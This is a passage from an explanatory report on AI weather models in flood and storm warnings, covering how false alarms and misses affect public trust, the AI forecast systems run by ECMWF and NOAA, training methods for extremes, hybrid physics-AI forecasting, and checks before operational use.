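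Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people in flood-prone Kyushu. People who believed that false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but this belief was not significantly related to the actual false alarm ratio. The link between the belief and evacuation was weaker among people who felt pleased or relieved after a false alarm. By contrast, Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, found that perceived false alarms had no significant effect on protective actions among 419 residents of Chiba who had been under a heavy-rain warning in 2023.

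Japan's record also shows that an agency can reduce missed events and false alarms at the same time. Kotani and colleagues report that the share of floods for which the Japan Meteorological Agency had issued a warning rose from 80% in 2012 to 95% in 2017, while the false-alarm ratio fell from 83% to 59%. The agency had improved the rainfall indices it used for its warnings. In the United States, by contrast, the NWS put more emphasis on reducing false alarms after 2012, and Lim and colleagues note that the share of tornadoes with a warning fell along with the false-alarm ratio.

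### What a miss does to trust

Misses can damage trust too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) matched a large survey from tornado-prone regions with NWS records. According to Kotani and colleagues' summary, residents of areas with more misses thought misses were more common, and the same held for false alarms. People who perceived more of either error trusted the NWS less, and those who trusted it less were less willing to act on a future warning.

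Respondents answered questions about a hypothetical warning, and the direction of causation is uncertain because people who already distrust an agency may remember more of its mistakes. Still, the findings give a weather service reason to doubt that withholding warnings protects its reputation.

A miss may also make people more afraid of the hazard. Kotani and colleagues describe a survey by Okumura and colleagues (2001) of residents affected by landslides in Hiroshima. Residents thought the next evacuation advisory was less likely to mean real damage after a hypothetical false alarm, and more likely to after a miss. People can therefore lose confidence in the agency but be more willing to evacuate next time. Kotani and colleagues found no clear link between misses and casualties in the 2018 floods, but this is weak evidence that no link exists because it rests on only four values.

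Frequent warnings can make a later miss more dangerous. In an experiment by Oikawa and Katada (2016), also described by Kotani and colleagues, a policy of frequent advisories increased evacuation at first, but the benefit faded. Participants also came to treat the absence of an advisory as a reason to stay. Residents used to receiving warnings about every possible flood may assume they are safe when no warning comes, which is dangerous if the model behind the warnings misses the most extreme events.

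### Giving the probability with the warning

Experiments suggest that a service can limit the damage from false alarms by giving probabilities. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice. Participants saw a temperature forecast, and some also got advice from a decision aid. When nine more false alarms brought the aid's total to 38 in 56 recommendations to salt, participants followed its advice less often, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The effect was moderate, and Lim and colleagues point out that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Including the probability of freezing did help.

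*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game built on the cost-loss rule. More players took protective action when given probabilities than when given flat recommendations, because a recommendation that sounds certain looks wrong whenever nothing happens. Giving players both kept most of the benefit of each.

The players in both experiments had time to learn and little at stake, unlike a family that gets a flood alert at night. But the finding favors ensembles, which already provide probabilities. If the model's probabilities are reliable, a warning of "a 10% chance of a flood that could reach the first floor" is still correct on the nine days out of ten when the river stays in its banks.

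How a service explains a false alarm may also matter. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that Japanese authorities call a false alarm a *suburi* (a practice swing in baseball) instead of a *karaburi* (a swing and a miss). They have not tested whether the new word changes what people do.

### Trust in AI forecasts

The warning studies measured trust in a weather service, not in the model behind its forecasts, so they offer only indirect evidence about trust in AI. Hurricane Melissa provides some evidence about forecasters' trust. The National Hurricane Center drew on DeepMind's model for the track, but did not immediately forecast Category 5 when most of the model's ensemble members did. The forecasters evidently trusted the model, but not enough to follow it automatically.

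*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes studies in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust in an alarm system, so that they responded more slowly or less often. Operators with high trust relied on the automation more. If forecasters behave the same way, a few good seasons could lead them to rely on an AI model in a kind of storm that was missing from its training data. This possibility is extrapolated from research on other workplaces rather than weather offices.

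Emergency managers and the public usually get warnings from the weather service, and many may not know which models contributed to them. Their trust in AI forecasts may therefore depend mostly on their trust in the service, at least until a prominent failure draws attention to the model.

People might lose more trust after a miss blamed on AI than after a human one, but this is conjecture. They might judge the AI miss more harshly because nobody can explain how the model made its forecast, or because they suspect that the weather service replaced its experts to save money. They might judge it less harshly if they see the model as one tool among several and a forecaster still signed the warning. Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups the same series of hits and misses, telling one group that an AI model made the forecasts and the other that a forecaster did, and comparing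 how many people in each group act on the next warning.

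## Training for extremes, and running two kinds of forecast at ECMWF and NOAA

ECMWF and NOAA now run AI weather models every day alongside their physics-based models, so forecasters can compare two kinds of forecast for the same storm. Developers are also trying to improve the AI models' forecasts of extremes, with methods that range from changing a few numbers in the loss function to running a fine-scale physics-based model on top of the AI forecast.

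### The AI systems in daily use

| System | Forecasts per run | In operation since | Latest upgrade | Weaknesses the centre lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single (ECMWF) | 1 | February 2025 | May 2026 | Too smooth; misses local rain peaks; cyclone winds too weak |
| AIFS ENS (ECMWF) | 51 | July 2025 | May 2026 | Too much spread; false light rain in dry regions |
| AIGFS (NOAA) | 1 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Cyclone intensity |
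| AIGEFS (NOAA) | 31 | December 2025 | – | Range of outcomes |
| HGEFS (NOAA) | 62 | December 2025 | – | Cyclone intensity |

According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, a page for forecasters, smoothing weakens features smaller than about 1,000 km. The 28 km grid makes this weakening worse for local extremes, such as a cloudburst over a mountain. AIFS also produces less thunderstorm rain than the IFS. In a February 2025 test, it made up 47% of the world's rain in AIFS and 56% in the IFS, and ECMWF says it is hard to verify which is right.

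The May 2026 version of AIFS Single produces somewhat less smooth forecasts, with more realistic rising and sinking air. Clare and colleagues report that these improvements did not directly produce better scores, so a team that looked only at average error might have seen little point in them. AIFS now also forecasts ocean waves, and its wave height errors are about 10% smaller than the IFS's.

NOAA built AIGFS by further training GraphCast on NOAA's own analyses. A 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing that GFS needs, according to the announcement reprinted in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). The first version forecast cyclone tracks better than GFS at longer lead times, but it forecast cyclone intensity worse. The announcement is inconsistent about the AI ensemble, AIGEFS, saying in one place that it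 extends forecast skill by 18 to 24 hours over the physics-based ensemble, GEFS, and in another that the two are comparable.

HGEFS pools the 31 members of the physics-based GEFS with the 31 members of an AI ensemble. It beats both ensembles on most measures, but NOAA (2025) found that it forecast hurricane intensity less accurately than GEFS alone. Pooling probably explains this. If 12 of the physics-based members show a Category 4 hurricane and none of the AI members do, the forecast chance of one falls from 39% in GEFS to 19% in HGEFS.

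All these forecasts reach the public through forecasters. ECMWF supplies its output to national weather services, which issue the warnings, and NOAA provides its AI models as guidance for forecasters. The AI product closest to a warning is perhaps the cyclone tracks that ECMWF added in May 2026. ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* describes 52 tracks, produced four times a day and extending up to 15 days ahead. Because the forecast winds are too weak, a forecaster would do well to use the tracks for a storm's path and other sources for its strength.

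### Heavier weights on extremes

A developer can make errors on extreme days count for more in training. This needs no extra computing, but it moves the forecast without adding any knowledge. In the valley where a storm stalls one day in ten, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error was 29 mm. If the developer multiplies the errors on flood days by nine, the best forecast becomes

(0.1 × 9 × 200 + 0.9 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 9 + 0.9) = 105 mm.

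The forecast now exceeds the 100 mm warning threshold on every such day, so over 100 of them the service warns of all ten floods and issues 90 false alarms. The service could have got the same result from the old model by lowering its threshold to 25 mm.

An ensemble trained on a probability score has the same problem. With the same weights, it scores best by giving the flood a 50% chance when the true chance is 10%. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this because it puts extra weight on high rainfall amounts every day, whether or not a flood follows. Weighting still can't add storms that are missing from the training data. In the Swiss river experiment, extra weight on the largest errors hardly raised the highest flow the networks predicted.

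Weights can also cause unexpected errors. The first operational version of AIFS Single kept forecasting rain at particular points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, even under high pressure and clear skies. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF found that training had put too much emphasis on soil moisture, so the model had learned a false link between wet soil and rain. Cutting the weight on soil moisture a hundredfold removed the fault, and ECMWF released the corrected version in the summer of 2025. That weight applied to a variable and not to extremes, but the error is a reason to check the whole forecast after changing any weight.

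### Probability scores and a different loss

Training an ensemble on a probability score has the best evidence so far. WeatherNext 2, which was trained this way, gave better probabilities of record heat in 2022 than the IFS ensemble. This training takes more computing because the model must produce several forecasts for each example. The method only addresses smoothing, and AIFS's ensemble version still did poorly on India's heaviest rain.

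An ensemble's spread, or how much its members differ from each other, also has to match the size of its forecast errors. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that AIFS ENS has too much spread. If the expected high is 36°C and the true uncertainty (standard deviation) is 2°C, the chance of passing 40°C is 2.3%, but an ensemble with a spread of 2.5°C would put it at 5.5%. A service that warns at 5% would then issue an unnecessary warning. A statistical correction can narrow the spread if the service has enough past forecasts from the same model version.

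NOAA took another route with AIGFS, which produces a single forecast. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) describes a new loss, introduced on 27 July, that compares the forecast and the truth by the size of their weather features instead of point by point. With the old loss, the model gained by weakening any feature that it couldn't place exactly. Let *a* be the strength of the forecast features relative to the real ones, and ρ the correlation between their positions. The squared error is then proportional to

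1 + *a*² − 2*a*ρ,

which is lowest at *a* = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, the best forecast has features at half their real strength. A loss that scores strength separately from position can remove this incentive. The price is a larger typical error, since a full-strength storm in the wrong place is heavily penalised at every point.

The new loss also uses wind speed and direction instead of the west–east and south–north components of the wind. Those components cancel when opposing winds are averaged. The upgrade trains the model on forecasts up to 72 hours ahead. Such training encouraged blur in the original GraphCast, so the new loss may also have to offset that effect.

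The Weather Service says the changes improve forecasts of cyclone intensity and rain and reduce the blurring, but gives no figures. NOAA's *Change Log* describes intensity forecasts with the new loss function as comparable to those of GFS. That is a modest standard, because GFS was far behind the official intensity forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season.

### Simulated storms as training data

Neither weights nor a better loss function can help with a storm unlike any in the training data. Sun and colleagues therefore want to simulate hundreds or thousands of years of weather with a physics-based model and add the strongest cyclones and floods to that data. The evidence for this is indirect. In the cyclone experiment, training on real storms from one ocean helped the models forecast equally strong storms in another.

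ECMWF trained the current AIFS without such storms. It trained the ensemble on ERA5 for 1979–2022 and then on its own analyses for 2018–2024. At NOAA, the *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls for special training sets of high-impact events, mainly to help products that flag unusual weather. In *Transforming NOAA Data Assimilation with Machine Learning* (2026), the NOAA Science Advisory Board also says extreme weather may need larger training sets.

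Long simulations take a lot of computing power, and an AI model trained on them would learn their faults. If the physics-based model makes thunderstorms too weak, as ERA5's does, training on a thousand extra years of its rain would only reinforce the error. The developer also has to choose how many simulated storms to add. With too many, the network would overestimate how often disasters occur, as it would with weights that are too heavy.

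### Adversarial training for sharper rain

Lee and colleagues trained the rain network in South Korea using radar measurements of real rain and a second network, the critic. The first network, the generator, turns the winds, temperatures and humidity of an HRES forecast into a rain map. The critic examines patches about 270 km wide and learns to distinguish the generator's maps from radar maps. The generator is penalised whenever the critic identifies one of its maps, and blurred maps are easy to identify, so it learns to produce sharp ones. A second penalty, for errors in the rain amounts, has 100 times the weight and keeps the map close to the measurements.

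In the summer of 2024, when this network gave the best forecasts of heavy rain, it predicted falls of 25 mm in six hours about as often as they occurred. One day ahead, it predicted slightly too few falls of 50 mm. The sharpness of its forecasts evidently didn't cause many false alarms, which are the obvious risk with a method that rewards realistic-looking rain.

But the network depends entirely on the weather forecast it receives. Lee and colleagues trained it as if HRES were perfect, using forecasts only 6 to 15 hours ahead. On 9 July 2024, when more than 200 mm fell in a day, HRES placed the low-pressure centre slightly too far north. The network takes the pressure pattern from HRES, so it cannot detect that the low is in the wrong place. A sharp map could then mislead forecasters more than a blurred one, because it looks so much like a real storm.

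The method also needs dense radar coverage, which much of the world lacks, and three summers of data contain few of the worst floods. A service that wanted to use the method with AIFS would probably have to retrain the network, because it learned from the output of a physics-based model.

### AI forecasts that drive a physics-based model

Arasa Agudo and colleagues used the regional model WRF to restore the wind gusts that AIFS had lost in three Spanish storms. AIFS supplied the weather at the start of each run and at the edges of the region, and WRF calculated the detail inside on a 3 km grid. The researchers repeated every run with GFS in place of AIFS.

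Adding WRF changed the forecast gusts from much too weak to an average of 4–15 km/h too strong, and produced the warnings that had been missing. The runs driven by GFS gave much the same result, so the improvement came mostly from WRF. During Storm Martinho, both global models forecast less than 60 km/h in places where gusts exceeded 100 km/h.

For Martinho's rainfall, the runs driven by AIFS correlated better with the gauges but overestimated the amount by up to 44 mm. At some stations they predicted more than 200 mm where less than 50 mm fell, an error that the researchers consider too large for operational use. A service that adopted this system might miss fewer gust warnings but issue more false rain warnings.

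The test was also hard for AIFS. It covered seven days, with no forecast more than 24 hours ahead, whereas AI models usually gain their advantage after a day or two. AIFS's public data also gave WRF less than half as many levels near the ground as GFS's did. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasts three to five days ahead, when the method would be most useful. The method also loses much of AI forecasting's appeal for a poor country, because somebody still has to run a 3 km model.

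*Spectral nudging* links the two kinds of model more closely. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), the IFS runs as usual, but the program keeps adjusting its largest weather patterns towards those in an AI forecast. It adjusts only patterns roughly 1,900 km or longer, so the AI model can use a coarse 120 km grid. The winds that steer a hurricane would then come mainly from the AI model, which forecasts them well, while the IFS would simulate the storm's core. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) extends the method to ensembles. Nudging doesn't reduce computing, because it needs both the full physics-based run and an AI run.

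### What running both protects against

A second model is most useful when it fails on different storms from the first. The AI models trained on data without strong cyclones produced 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee that agreed with each other and were all wrong. A physics-based forecast of a much stronger hurricane would have given a forecaster a reason to doubt them. Similarly, ECMWF's AI ensemble missed Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification, but some members of the IFS ensemble predicted it. A second model helps only if the forecaster takes the disagreement seriously, which is harder after several seasons in which the AI model has usually been right.

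Running both kinds of forecast doesn't protect against errors in the analysis that both models start from. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, tested how ECMWF's upgrade of the IFS would affect AI forecasts. They ran several AI models from the new analyses for two months of early 2026 and compared the results with forecasts from the old analyses. The IFS forecasts improved, but none of the AI models did, and three of them (GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing AIFS) got worse.

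Those three had further training on ECMWF's recent analyses, which makes forecasts more accurate but also more sensitive to changes in those analyses. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were trained only on ERA5, and the change made little difference to them. GraphCast's six-day forecasts became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the new system treats sea ice differently. An AI model can lose accuracy as soon as the analyses it starts from change, even if the model itself stays the same. ECMWF retrained AIFS in time, but other organisations that start models from its analyses can expect the same problem.

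At NOAA, too, the AI and physics-based forecasts start from the same family of analyses. HGEFS has 62 members from two very different models, but if the analysis puts a hurricane 100 km too far east, most of the 62 may well begin with that error. Comparing NOAA's forecasts with ECMWF's protects better against such errors because each centre makes its own analysis, although both use many of the same satellite observations.

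### Should some physics-based runs stop?

The argument for retiring physics-based runs begins with how little computing AI models need. AIGEFS uses 9% of the computing of GEFS, so the computing for one 31-member GEFS ensemble could produce about 340 AI members. For a flood with a 1% chance, the probability that at least one member shows it rises from 27% with 31 members to 97% with 340. The NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Options for framing NOAA weather and water modeling as a foundational component* (2026) treats the speed of AI models, and the very large ensembles it allows, as their most important feature.

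Forecasters also have limited time to reconcile results from the separate systems that NOAA runs for different purposes. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) argues that a single AI system for short and medium range would leave them with fewer results to reconcile. The existing physics-based systems are not fully independent, because HRRR takes the weather at the edges of its forecast area from GFS.

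If a model cannot produce the flood at all, 340 forecasts are no better than 31. The usual reply also cites the analysis, which data assimilation builds using a physics-based forecast. This is a good reason to keep a physics-based model but a weak one for running it out to 15 days, because the analysis needs a forecast of only a few hours. Even that need may shrink, as Du and colleagues plan to test AI forecasts in this role. However, the Science Advisory Board found in March 2026 that progress in using machine learning to assimilate observations was still limited.

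Those who would keep the long runs find two other replies stronger. HGEFS outperforms the AI ensemble, so dropping its physics-based half would make NOAA's forecasts worse on most measures. Once a centre stops running a model, it is also hard to revive, because the people who understand it leave. The Science Advisory Board reports that US budget cuts have already depleted modelling expertise at NOAA and elsewhere.

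On present evidence, a long-range run that adds little to an AI ensemble's forecast of ordinary weather is the easiest to give up. The hurricane model HAFS and 3 km models such as HRRR have a much better claim to stay, because they do best at what AI models do worst. (ECMWF's removal of HRES in 2026 is no precedent, since an identical physics-based forecast remains in the ensemble.)

### What to check before a model feeds warnings

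The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, requires careful verification before AI products go into operational use. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* lists skill, physical consistency, robustness, and performance across regions and events as points of comparison. WMO experts are still developing the verification methods, and the guidance sets no pass mark, so each national weather service has to decide for itself how many missed floods it will accept.

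The test should start with the weather service's own rain gauges, river gauges and weather stations, because a model can match ERA5 closely and still forecast far less rain than fell. It should use the real warning thresholds and include every day, including quiet ones, so that it counts false alarms as well as misses. It should also use the forecast as forecasters will see it, after any statistical correction.

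Such a test provides little evidence about the rarest events. If a model caught eight of a district's last ten floods, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Pooling results from districts with a similar climate narrows the range. For events more extreme than any in the local record, the service can check whether the training data include equally strong storms of the same kind anywhere in the world. If they don't, a reassuring AI forecast of the storm's strength deserves little weight. WMO's *AI for Seamless Numerical Weather-Climate Prediction* calls it "still unknown" how effectively AI models forecast extremes. That is now too pessimistic for heat and cold, but it remains fair for floods.

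Checking whether a forecast is physically consistent can expose a model's faults before a disaster occurs. For example, ECMWF has seen AIFS forecast rain without cloud. A forecaster can also check whether a cyclone's winds fit its pressure, or whether the rain over a mountain range fits the moist air blowing towards it.

Services need to repeat the tests whenever the AI model, its starting analyses or the statistical correction changes, because a model that passed last year may not pass now. ECMWF refits its rain correction, ecPoint, with every IFS upgrade. The 2026 refit followed a change that carries rain from thunderstorms over the sea further inland (ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026)). In the Valencia forecasts, the IFS had kept the rain too close to the coast. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced public verification of NOAA's three AI systems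 from 17 June, six months after they went into operation.

Before relying on a new model, a service can run it for a season without using it for warnings. In a WMO pilot project in Malawi, local forecasters produce AI forecasts with a Norwegian model, compare them with their existing forecasts and judge whether they are useful for early warnings. A season may pass without a serious flood, but forecasters still learn what errors the model usually makes.

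WMO holds that national services must remain the authoritative source of public warnings and that human experts remain responsible for judging what the AI produces. In October 2025 its Congress approved technical regulations to support the services' role in national law (WMO, *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*). In *Forecasting the Future*, Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues (2025) expect that some routine forecasts may become fully automatic, but that people will probably keep checking warnings that protect lives.

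Human review adds little if the forecaster sees only an AI forecast and has no time to question it. The service should decide in advance what forecasters do when the two kinds of model disagree. For example, it could require a forecaster to look at the highest ensemble members from both before deciding against a red warning. It should also name the person who makes that decision overnight.
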